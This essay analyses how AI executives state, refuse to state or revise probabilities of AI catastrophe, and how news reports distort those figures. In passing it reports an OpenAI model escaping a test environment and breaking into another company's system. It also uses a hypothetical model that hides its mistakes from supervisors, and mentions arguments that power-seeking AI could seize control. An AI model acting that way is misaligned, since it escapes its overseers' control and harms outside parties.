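An executive who wanted to reassure investors and alarm politicians might give the lower number on an investor's podcast and the higher one in Washington. Amodei's answers only partly fit that pattern, because Bartlett's audience had also heard the 25%, as the top of the range. The figure changed very little while Anthropic grew from a start-up that had recently taken money from Amazon into a company worth $965 billion. Anthropic's incentives to frighten or reassure people must have changed considerably in that time, so the stable figure is slight evidence that those incentives don't determine it. But Amodei may have kept repeating the figure because it had become well known, and by June 2026 an interviewer was stating it for him.

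### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, and the press quoted its prospectus as warning of "existential risks to humanity". An investor can't tell from that phrase whether the company's leaders think the chance is 1% or 25%. American securities rules require a company to describe the material risks of an investment, but not to estimate how likely they are. A company's lawyers have little reason to volunteer a percentage that shareholders could later quote in court.

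If the head of a drug company told a conference that there was a 25% chance of its main product going really, really badly, investors would expect the prospectus to discuss the figure. Anthropic could fairly reply that nobody has measured the risk from AI, and that Amodei was giving a personal guess about a whole industry. Investors also have a reason not to demand that discussion, because a collapse of civilisation would ruin their other holdings too, so the danger doesn't make Anthropic's shares look worse than other companies'.

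The phrase in the prospectus is compatible with Amodei's figure but much less useful for checking whether he means it. "Existential" also suggests extinction or something equally final, which is narrower than things going badly.

### Elon Musk

Musk's usual range is 10% to 20%, which he seems to have taken from Geoffrey Hinton. In March 2024 he told the Abundance Summit, a conference for entrepreneurs, that there was some chance AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton that it was about 10% or 20%. He added that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. The year before, he had founded xAI, the AI company that makes the Grok chatbot.

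| Date | Setting | Event | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Rolling Stone profile | People succeed in making AI safe | None | 5–10% |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | AI ends humanity | None | 10% or 20% |
| October 2024 | Investment conference in Riyadh, by video | AI "goes bad" | None | 10–20% |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "Annihilation" | None | 20% |
| March 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz's podcast | Killer robots annihilate humanity | Five to ten years | 20%, "maybe 10%" |

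Musk's four answers from 2024 and 2025 are very similar, but they describe different events. "Goes bad" could cover far more than the end of humanity, so someone who gives both the same probability is either treating them as one event or not thinking hard about the difference. The deadline he gave Cruz also makes the figure harder to interpret. A 20% risk over ten years comes to about 49% over thirty if it continues at the same rate. Someone who first meant 20% as the total risk for all time, and then gave 20% for the next decade alone, would have become much more worried. Musk halved his answer to Cruz within the same exchange, so he was probably just giving his usual number.

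The range came from Hinton, so Musk's repeating it adds little independent evidence about the danger. Musk may also have adopted a number that Hinton had already lowered out of respect for less worried colleagues. Musk can still be sincere in repeating the figure if he trusts Hinton's judgment and would act on the number.

Musk's 2017 remark is the only sign of a large change in his estimate. A 5% to 10% chance of making AI safe implies a 90% to 95% chance of failing, compared with the 10% to 20% chance of disaster he gave seven years later. He founded xAI in between, and the need to attract investors could have given him a reason to sound more optimistic. But he also had a reason to sound gloomy in 2017, because he was promoting Neuralink, his brain-implant company, partly as a way for people to keep up with AI. The two figures also measure different things. AI could be unsafe in many ways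 without killing everyone, so a 90% chance of failing to make it safe is compatible with a 20% chance of extinction.

Some of Musk's private emails, which OpenAI published after he sued the company in 2024, include a probability about business. In December 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, their chance of being relevant compared with Google's DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI then changed a great deal and raised billions of dollars, so its success doesn't prove him wrong. But the email does show that Musk sometimes uses exact-looking percentages for emphasis, since few careful forecasters would give any company a zero chance of success.

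Since then he has also described the risk without using numbers. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good. Axios quoted him as adding that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. "Most likely" good is consistent with any risk below 50%. The second half of the remark is more informative, because it explains how someone could believe in a 20% risk of annihilation and still build AI. He would be sincere, though wrong to accept such a risk on everyone else's behalf.

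### Legg, Leike, Shear, Mostaque and Mann

Five other leaders have one widely quoted figure each.

| Speaker | When | Position at the time | Event and deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Co-founder of DeepMind | Extinction within a year of human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Jan Leike | By July 2023 | Led alignment research at OpenAI | Doom, no deadline | 10–90% |
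| Emmett Shear | 2023 | Former chief executive of Twitch | Doom, no deadline | 5–50% |
| Emad Mostaque | December 2024 | Running a new AI venture after leaving Stability AI | Doom, "undefined time period" | 50% |
| Benjamin Mann | July 2025 | Co-founder of Anthropic | Existential or extremely bad outcome, no deadline | 0–10% |

Legg gave his answer in a 2011 written interview for LessWrong, three years before Google bought DeepMind. He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In the same interview he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, so the condition attached to his forecast may soon be met. His answer specified both an event and a period, and no answer he has given since is more clearly defined.

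Leike's range is so wide that it shows little more than his refusal to be confident. He could have moved from 15% to 85% since 2023 without contradicting himself. Shear, who spoke on Bartlett's podcast a few months before Amodei did, compared his range to the gap between the prices at which a trader will buy and sell, which is wide when the trader is very unsure what something is worth. The comparison is a sensible way to describe uncertainty, but someone deciding whether to build a dangerous machine needs a narrower range. Shear faced such a decision in November 2023, when OpenAI's board made him interim chief executive for a few days.

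Mann's figure is the most useful of the five because it can be compared with Amodei's. Both men co-founded Anthropic, presumably see much of the same research, and spoke about two months apart. Mann's "extremely bad outcome" is also close to Amodei's "really, really badly", but Mann gave at most 10% and Amodei gave 25%. The disagreement makes it less likely that Anthropic's founders agreed on a number to impress the public. It also shows that Amodei's 25% is his own judgment rather than a figure that follows directly from the company's research.

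Some of these five also had less at stake in their answers than the head of a large AI company would. Shear wasn't running an AI company when he spoke, and Legg's company was a small start-up with no product. Their figures are weak evidence of how people answer when they are about to sell shares worth billions of dollars.

### How lists and news reports distort the figures

A widely read online table of p(doom) values dates Amodei's "10–25%" to 17 September 2025. He said 25% that day, and the range was almost two years old, so the entry hides the only possible change in his figures. The same table gives Legg's estimate, 5% to 50%, the date 23 May 2025, which is when one of its editors looked up the 2011 interview it came from. In 2011 Legg was the co-founder of a year-old start-up, guessing about a technology that he thought was more than a decade away. Readers of the table will think he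 gave the estimate recently, as one of Google DeepMind's most senior scientists.

Writers also cut a range down to its highest number. On 17 October 2023 Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) correctly quoted Amodei as giving a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. Eight days later NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) also quoted him correctly, but its headline gave AI a "One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans", which dropped the 10% and changed catastrophe to extinction. Axios made a milder version of the first mistake in 2025, reporting that Amodei had given a p(doom) of 25% in the past. That makes his answer in Washington look like an exact repetition. Readers of the NewsBusters headline would instead think he had become less worried, moving from a 25% chance of extinction to a 25% chance of something vaguer.

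Changes to the event being estimated are harder to notice, because the percentage stays the same. In June 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, then listed Amodei's 10% to 25% under that definition. The column also said that the makers of AI see a chance of "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5" that it wipes out our species. Amodei's 2023 figure included wars, misuse and social breakdown, most of which would leave many people alive. The web address of Windows Central's report on the Washington conference instead understates the event, giving a 25% chance that AI "threatens job losses".

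Axios also reported the same two executives' estimates differently in two articles on 9 September 2026. Scribner's article put Amodei's estimate at 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome" and Musk's at "around 20%". The other, an account of the extinction debate, put Amodei's at 25% and Musk's at "as high as 20%". Neither mentioned the 10% that Musk has usually given along with the 20%. Readers could mistake these differences in reporting for changes in the executives' views.

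The Bloomberg interview can be mistaken for several separate pieces of evidence. A website that collects executives' interviews dates *Inside Anthropic* to 11 November 2024, although the documentary's title includes the year 2026. It lists the longer version under 17 June 2026, and a repost of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* under 20 June. Someone who copied these dates would think that Amodei had given his range once in 2024 and twice in one week of 2026. According to one of the site's summaries, he "estimated" a 10% to 25% chance of collapse, and according to the list of main points below it, he "reaffirmed" that range. In the documentary, Chang stated the range and Amodei did not dispute it.

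The AI Corner's newsletter *Dario Amodei's full picture* then made him sound even firmer. It put Chang's sentence about the plane and Amodei's reply inside one pair of quotation marks, so Amodei seems to raise the comparison himself. It said he "holds the number under pressure", although Chang never challenged the number. It also misreported his remark that half of what Anthropic does is aimed at reducing the risk as a claim about half of the company's operating budget. That mistake matters for judging his sincerity, because spending half the budget on safety would be costly and therefore good evidence that he means what he says. His remark is weaker evidence, since anyone can say in an interview that half of their company's work is about safety.

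Most of these errors make the speaker look more alarmed or more definite than he was. Headline writers have a reason to prefer the top of a range, and "extinction" is shorter and more striking than a list of ways societies might fail. Executives don't control how they are quoted, but one who wants attention can let the exaggerated version circulate and, if somebody objects, truthfully reply that he never said it.

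### Which of the figures can be compared

Without duplicates and misquotations, Amodei's record contains two percentages that he gave himself and one that he let stand. They are consistent with one another and refer to roughly similar events. Musk's four answers from 2024 and 2025 are also consistent if we ignore the changes in the events he describes and the deadline in one answer. Each man has been stable in that he keeps returning to the same range.

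That stability is weak evidence of sincerity, because the executives' ranges are wide and most of their answers specify no time frame. Suppose Amodei's credence had doubled from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2026, or fallen by half over the same period from 24% to 12%. In either case, he could have truthfully repeated "10% to 25%" throughout. A listener would catch him in a contradiction only if he gave a figure well outside the range, such as 2% or 60%.

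Musk's 2017 figure can't be compared with his later ones, because it is about making AI safe and they are about annihilation. Amodei's 25% and the ">10%" given by Evan Hubinger, one of his research leads, also measure different outcomes. Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, and Amodei could agree with him and still say 25% for all the ways in which AI might go badly.

The few answers are also badly timed. Amodei gave his figures nearly two years apart, while a forecaster who reported every quarter would have given about eight in that time. By September 2026 he was telling CBS that AI had progressed faster than he had appreciated, and one of his research leads had just said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. A new answer to VandeHei's question would have shown whether any of this had changed his estimate.

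## Executives who decline to give a number

Before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman was warning that AI might end the world, but he won't put a probability on it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also describe the risk in words. A listener can still compare their statements from one year to the next, but must first work out which probabilities "very low" or "non-zero" could mean.

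### Sam Altman, 2015 to 2026

In a blog post in February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He ranked it above an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. A few months later he told a conference that AI would "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. ControlAI, a campaign group, includes both remarks in its collection of industry leaders' statements. Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted the second remark eleven years later in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*.

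Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of Altman's emails from the same months. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In June he proposed a laboratory that would treat safety as "a first-class requirement". The emails contain no probability, but they show him taking the danger seriously in private as well as in public. They are imperfect evidence because Altman wanted Musk's backing and Musk was already very worried about AI.

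In January 2023, Altman described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". Bove (2023) quoted the remark in the headline of *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*. That May, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories compared priorities rather than probabilities, though Fortune (2023) described the statement as a claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. In November, Altman told the podcast *Hard Fork* that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct.

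In October 2025 Sam Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously". When an interviewer asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he answered "Yes". The same month, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he worried less about an AI that sets out to seize power than about one that gradually and accidentally persuades everyone who talks to it.

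On 30 July 2026, a reporter asked Sam Altman for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, while he was in Washington to meet lawmakers and officials. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he said the odds were "very low" but refused to give a number or even a range. He said that anyone who could give one must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

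His tone then changed within weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that in August he told the podcaster David Senra that AI might escape human control, but that people frightened by that risk might give up too much liberty for safety. On 3 September he told Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, that the next models would be "sobering for everybody". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* noted that four days later he spoke enthusiastically about the companies people could build with OpenAI's newest model.

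On 11 September, three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Fortune's editor asked Altman whether there was a 10% chance of extinction. The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year* (2026) reports that he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that companies and governments should act as though they could not tolerate the risk. "Whether it's 10 or eight or six," he added, everyone involved had a tremendous responsibility. In October he told Vanity Fair that the chance of AI ending civilisation was "non-zero", according to 赵's *Altman深度访谈*, a Chinese summary of the interview.

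| When | Altman's words | What they rule out |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | "Probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | A risk smaller than that from other threats |
| Mid-2015 | AI will "probably, most likely" end the world | Anything below 50%, if he meant it literally |
| January 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | Zero |
| November 2023 | He doesn't think we will all go extinct | Anything above 50% |
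| October 2025 | "Big enough to take seriously"; still the greatest threat | A negligible risk |
| July 2026 | "Very low" | A moderate or high risk |
| September 2026 | He doesn't know how anyone could estimate 10% | Nothing |
| October 2026 | "Non-zero" | Zero |

### Whether one belief fits all of Altman's answers

Only the 2015 conference remark is hard to reconcile with "very low". It sounds like a joke, and if he meant it seriously, he had dropped the view by November 2023.

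An executive can call superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence without thinking catastrophe is likely, because few other things could kill everyone. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance that an asteroid or comet ends humanity's prospects this century at about one in a million. Even a 1% risk from AI would be ten thousand times as large.

A risk can also be both "very low" and "unacceptable". A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and most people would refuse that gamble while agreeing that 1% is low.

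Altman's answers in July and September are harder to reconcile. Someone who has no idea how to estimate a probability can't know that it is very low. Perhaps he meant that he could rule out large values but couldn't choose among the small ones, as someone might be sure that a stranger is under 60 without being able to guess her age. If so, he had a range in mind when he told TMZ that he wouldn't give one.

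Altman may have become more worried between the two interviews. He said he hadn't expected AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as soon as it did in September, according to Fortune. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that in the same interview he said OpenAI's biggest wake-up call was the escape from a test environment of one of its models, which then broke into another company's system. That incident can't explain the change, because Fortune had covered the escape on 22 July, eight days before he called the odds very low.

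Altman's "10 or eight or six" doesn't reveal his own estimate either. The interviewer had supplied the 10%, and Altman's point was that the exact figure didn't matter. The News International nonetheless reported that he considered even single-digit risks completely intolerable, and Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) added a deadline of the end of the decade.

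Nearly everything Altman has said since late 2023 is consistent with his putting the probability of catastrophe at either 5% or 0.5%. He could also have changed his estimate from either figure to the other without contradicting himself.

Altman's principles are harder to reconcile with his work than his estimates are with one another. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reported that he considers no gamble with humanity acceptable. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quoted him as saying that nobody should take actions that would "risk losing control of the future to AI". If the chance of catastrophe is non-zero and no gamble is acceptable, OpenAI should presumably stop building the technology. Altman could argue that the danger hardly depends on OpenAI because, as he told Musk in 2015,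 somebody else would build it anyway. He could also be using "risk" to mean a chance above some threshold, in which case his listeners need to know that number.

A threshold would also clarify what Altman told Politico in October. According to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, but not a serious loss of control. He didn't say how small the chance of such a loss would have to be for him to accept it.

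### Hassabis and Pichai

Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no p(doom) figure because a number would imply precision that didn't exist. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Earlier that year, according to ControlAI, he said it seemed insane to claim there was nothing to worry about. In January 2026, he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. These statements are consistent, and his position on a pause fits "non-negligible" better than "non-zero" alone, since few people would support a worldwide pause over a danger they thought they could ignore.

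In the same conversation with Fridman, however, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2030. Nobody has built human-level AI before either, so the lack of precedent can't be his whole reason for refusing to give a p(doom). He could reply that he watches AI's abilities improve every month, whereas the consequences depend on choices people haven't made yet. That is a good reason to be less precise about doom than about timing, but it doesn't explain why he describes the risk of doom with only an adjective.

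A month earlier, Pichai had said on Fridman's podcast that he thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but he was optimistic. He argued that if p(doom) really were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to bring it down.

Pichai's two statements are about different probabilities. The underlying risk is the chance of catastrophe if people don't respond, while his optimism is about the overall chance. On his account, a technology with a higher underlying risk could turn out slightly safer, because people would be alarmed enough to act. If the underlying risk is 5% and nobody acts, the overall risk is also 5%. If the underlying risk is 40% but people are so alarmed that they prevent the catastrophe nine times out of ten, the overall risk is 4%.

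The argument that humanity will step in depends on people noticing the danger in time, but some dangers, like some diseases, give no warning. The argument also depends on each company not leaving the response to others. If Google's leaders expect humanity to step in, and humanity expects Google's leaders to speak up if things get serious, nobody acts. Google's chief executive has better information than almost anyone, but calling the risk "pretty high" gives governments little idea how hard they should be working to reduce it.

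### Executives who put the risk near zero

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, considers extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that warnings of an AI threat to humanity were "complete B.S." He argues that chatbots lack much of what intelligence requires, that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate, and that engineers will design safe AI systems just as they learned to design safe jet engines.

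LeCun's asteroid comparison commits him to a view, because a comparison can be as informative as a percentage. Published lists convert his answer to "less than 0.01%", or one in 10,000. Ord's estimate of the asteroid risk, though, would make it less than one in a million per century, a hundred times lower. LeCun probably didn't have either figure in mind. But if he ever said 2%, everyone could see that he had changed his view, whereas no one could tell whether Altman had if he said the same.

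Other executives have dismissed the risk. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, but when he announced in July 2025 that Meta would pursue superintelligence, he accepted that it would raise "novel safety concerns". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work, and in January 2026 he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage by spreading a "doomer narrative". His dismissal can't rest on powerful AI being far away, because, as Fortune's interviewer noted, he had called OpenAI's latest model artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work.

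Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in November 2025 that people must avoid "at all costs" systems that can endlessly improve and adopt their own purposes. We can infer from this how bad he thinks such systems would be, but not how likely he thinks it is that someone will build them.

Huang sells chips to nearly all the companies involved, so he would have as much reason as anyone to frighten the public if that reliably sold AI. His reassurance suggests either that incentives differ between companies or that executives mostly say what they think, but it doesn't show which.

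### What people hear in "very unlikely"

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, found in 1951 that people can take the same verbal probability to mean very different odds. His office had warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

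In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. Many colleagues, whom he called poets, resisted. Several organisations have since adopted such scales, but the ranges differ.

| Phrase | Who defined it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly not" | Kent, 1964 | 2–12% |
| "Exceptionally unlikely" | The UN's climate panel | 0–1% |
| "Very unlikely" | The UN's climate panel | 0–10% |
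| "Very unlikely" | American intelligence agencies | 5–20% |
| "Highly unlikely" | British intelligence agencies | 10–20% |

An American intelligence analyst could therefore describe Musk's 10% to 20% as "very unlikely" and be following the rules.

Ordinary readers vary even more. When researchers ask for a single number without context, a typical answer for "very unlikely" is around 10%. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers sentences from the climate panel's reports and found that they read the phrases as closer to the middle of the scale than the panel intended, so low probabilities were read as higher. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people. Without guidance, participants' readings matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised that to 66%, while putting it behind a link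 or a pop-up barely helped.

Context also changes what a phrase means. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues (1986) found that people gave "likely" a higher number when a forecaster used it for snow in December than in October, because they combined the forecast with what they already expected. The effect was weaker for phrases at the low end, but if it applies at all to "very low", a listener who finds extinction by AI absurd will hear something near zero, and a worried one will hear several per cent. Each can think that Altman agrees with them. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people also read a phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe, so some listeners may hear a higher number because the warning is about extinction.

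Taken literally, "non-zero" excludes only impossibility, so LeCun could use it as truthfully as Hassabis. Listeners infer that the risk is small but worth discussing, and they are probably right, since someone who believed it was 60% wouldn't call it non-zero and someone who believed it was one in a trillion wouldn't bother to mention it. But a risk that is small but worth discussing could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

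Phrases that express the same probability can also lead people to different decisions. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) asked people whether a patient should try a treatment, telling some that there was "some possibility" it would help and others that this was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean about a 30% chance, but roughly nine in ten recommended the treatment after the first and only about a third after the second. An executive who consistently put the chance of catastrophe at 3% could truthfully call it "non-zero" to alarm people or "very low" to calm them, because the first phrase draws attention to the possible disaster and the second to the likelihood of escaping it.

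### Reasons to refuse

The simplest defence of Altman and Hassabis is that they have nothing to base a number on. Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases, but extinction by AI could belong to several. The risk looks tiny if AI is compared with earlier technologies, none of which killed everyone, and large if it is compared with the arrival of a more capable species, after which many others have died out. The record doesn't show which comparison is right. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of events such as a European war.

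Some philosophers argue that a reasonable person's degree of belief may be better described by a range, such as 1% to 20%, than by a single number. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. Someone with that range has no more reason to choose 7% than 12%. If Altman's belief is like that, any single figure would misreport it, and declining to give one would be more sincere.

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, argued against imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). In his example, someone thinks the chance of an event lies between 10% and 80%. A friend offers her a bet that wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. The first is favourable only if the chance is below 60%, the second only if it is above 40%. Her range extends past both limits, so most theories of imprecise credence allow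 her to turn down both bets, even though together they would pay her $5 whatever happened. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that she can notice this and accept both, a reply that seems fair when she knows both bets are coming.

Public reaction is also a practical concern. As Axios observed in September, people outside the laboratories increasingly hear such numbers as a safety alarm, and an executive who says "between 1% and 10%" should expect the higher figure to appear in the headline.

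### Reasons to answer anyway

Most of those arguments count against giving a single figure, but executives could give a range or a limit instead. Jan Leike gave a range of 10% to 90%, and Evan Hubinger gave only a lower limit. Altman could say "above 0.1% and below 10%", which would be consistent with everything he has said since 2023 and more informative than any of it. Even someone without a precise probability in mind can say roughly where their range begins and ends, though those limits may also be imprecise.

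The worry about misleading people applies at least as strongly to words. If a journalist exaggerates a 5% estimate, readers can check the original, but they can't look up what Altman meant by "very low". Wintle's result suggests that putting a numerical range next to the phrase would be an easy remedy.

Altman's own view of regulation strengthens the case for giving a number. He told Vanity Fair that the political process, not technology companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable, and compared AI with aviation, where planes still crash despite strict rules. Aviation regulators can make that decision because manufacturers have to give them failure rates. If legislators had asked Altman in July how likely his products were to kill everyone, he would have told them that the odds were very low but that he couldn't say how low. They would have had to decide how much risk to accept without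 an estimate from one of the people best placed to give one.

Vague answers also protect the speaker from correction. If Altman had said 1% in July and 8% in September, reporters would have asked why his estimate had changed. Because he gave no number, he could sound reassuring and then grave without anyone being able to show that it had. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen (1990) found that most people prefer to express their own uncertainty in words but want numbers from others, so executives may give vague answers without meaning to protect themselves.

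### Whether refusing is a sign of insincerity

Refusing to give a number is weak evidence of insincerity, because many sincere executives would also refuse. If 60% of sincere executives would refuse, and 80% of those who wanted to hide their views, a listener who started at even odds should move only to four to three in favour of concealment. The real proportions are unknown, but a refusal would be strong evidence only if the two groups behaved very differently.

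A refusal to give a probability of catastrophe is more informative when the executive makes numerical forecasts about other things. Someone who never makes them is probably just cautious. Hassabis gives numbers for human-level AI but not for catastrophe, and in October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, while admitting that it might fail. Altman does have an honest reason to distrust his forecasts. He told Senra that he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the economy much faster than it did. But a forecaster who has been wrong should give a wider range rather than none, and Altman still predicts the greatest boom in small businesses anyone has seen.

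"Very low" deserves more suspicion than a plain "I don't know", because it reassures an audience almost as much as a small number would, but the speaker can't be held to it. Altman said it on a day when he was meeting lawmakers about AI policy, and he dropped it six weeks later, when the public was frightened and Amodei was about to call for a slowdown. One would expect this from either an executive who adjusts his tone to his audience or one whose worry grew during an eventful summer. If Altman had told TMZ "under 2%", his answer to Fortune would have helped separate the two explanations, because he would have had to repeat the figure or explain why he no longer believed it.

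## How a sincere forecaster's number should move

Dario Amodei has given roughly the same probability of catastrophe for three years, while Sam Altman's tone went from reassuring to grave in six weeks. Neither pattern is suspicious in itself. How much a sincere person's figure should move depends on what they have learned and how much time has passed, and a listener can work out both effects with simple arithmetic.

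### One update, worked through

Imagine an executive who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2036 at 10%. Her researchers are about to check whether the company's newest model hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. She pictures 100 equally likely futures, 10 of which end in catastrophe. She expects the researchers to catch the model hiding mistakes in 6 of those 10, but in only 18 of the other 90.

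If they catch it, 24 of her futures are still possible and 6 of them end in catastrophe, so her figure should rise to 25%. If they find nothing, 76 futures are left, 4 of which end in catastrophe, and her figure should fall to about 5%.

This way of revising a probability is called Bayesian updating. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is in one kind of future than in the other. Here the bad result is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming (60% against 20%), so it triples the odds of catastrophe from 1:9 to 3:9.

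A colleague who agreed about the check but started at 50% would go up to 75%. He would move 25 points and the executive 15, although they interpreted the evidence the same way. An outsider therefore can't say how many points a piece of news should have added to someone's figure without knowing where they started.

### Today's credence is the average of tomorrow's

Before the check, the executive has a 24% chance of ending up at 25% and a 76% chance of ending up at about 5%. The average of these figures, weighted by their chances, is 10%, which is already her credence. Whatever evidence she might be about to see, the weighted average of her possible later credences should equal her current one. If she expected her credence to average 15% tomorrow, she would have good reason to say 15% today.

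A rational forecaster can follow this rule and still predict the direction of her own next change, though people often assume she can't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election is also 99% sure that her confidence will rise when she opens the newspaper. But it can rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99, so the average change is zero. The executive in the example can likewise predict that she will probably become a little less worried.

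A forecaster can expect to grow more worried about something that probably won't happen. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger is 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and knows that if there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her risk of dying is therefore 8% now, but there is an 80% chance she will see no sign after the first mile, which will raise her risk to 10%.

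An executive who expects superintelligence may be in a similar position. The imaginary chief executive who gave three honest answers put the chance of losing control at 10% overall and 30% if somebody built superintelligence. Her overall figure should rise towards 30% as it becomes clear that somebody will build it in time, even if she learns nothing new about how dangerous it is.

The rule still limits how far a credence is likely to move. Nobody can, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 50% chance to their credence ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its ever rising tenfold, because their average expected future credence would then be higher than their present one. An executive who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% should see at most a 40% chance of ever raising it to 25%.

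The limit is strictest for people who give tiny probabilities. Carlsmith applied it to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should be at least 99.998% sure that no evidence will ever raise it to 1%.

### Joe Carlsmith's revision

Carlsmith thinks honest people often break the rule, because a danger feels less real from a distance. He imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, so their overall figure before GPT-6 arrived should have been 42%. But if they judged by how worried they felt, they might say 10%, and then become far more frightened when a model they had expected arrived.

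He admitted to a similar mistake. In April 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he divided one argument for catastrophe into six steps. The first was that people would become able to build AI systems that could plan and outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as science and strategy. The last was that it would be an existential catastrophe if such systems seized power. He gave each step a rough probability and arrived at about 5% by 2070. In May 2022 he added a dated note raising the estimate to more than 10%, and left the original figure in place.

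He had realised soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. He had estimated a 65% chance that somebody would develop the relevant systems by 2070, so an overall risk of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% once they existed. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that.

By his own rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his estimate would probably never double. He wasn't sure that the evidence he had seen since then justified the change, and concluded that he might have been wrong. He thinks it is better to say "oops" than to defend an old number.

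Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled in about a year without any clear news to explain it, and there is no reason to doubt his sincerity. If an executive's figure did the same, many listeners would suspect that the company's interests had changed. They should first ask for the reasoning. Carlsmith could point to two of his own numbers that didn't fit his expectations, and someone who had changed a figure to please an audience would find it harder to give such an explanation.

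His essay also suggests a way to test whether fast AI progress justifies a rise in an executive's figure. Progress is a good reason to become more worried if it came as a surprise, as Amodei told CBS it had, but a weaker one for an executive who had predicted it for years, because the earlier figure should have allowed for it.

### Fixed deadlines and rolling horizons

A forecaster's figure can change as time passes, even without news. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 25% and thinks the risk is the same every year. The yearly risk is then about 2.8%, because a 97.2% chance of surviving each year gives about a 75% chance of surviving all ten.

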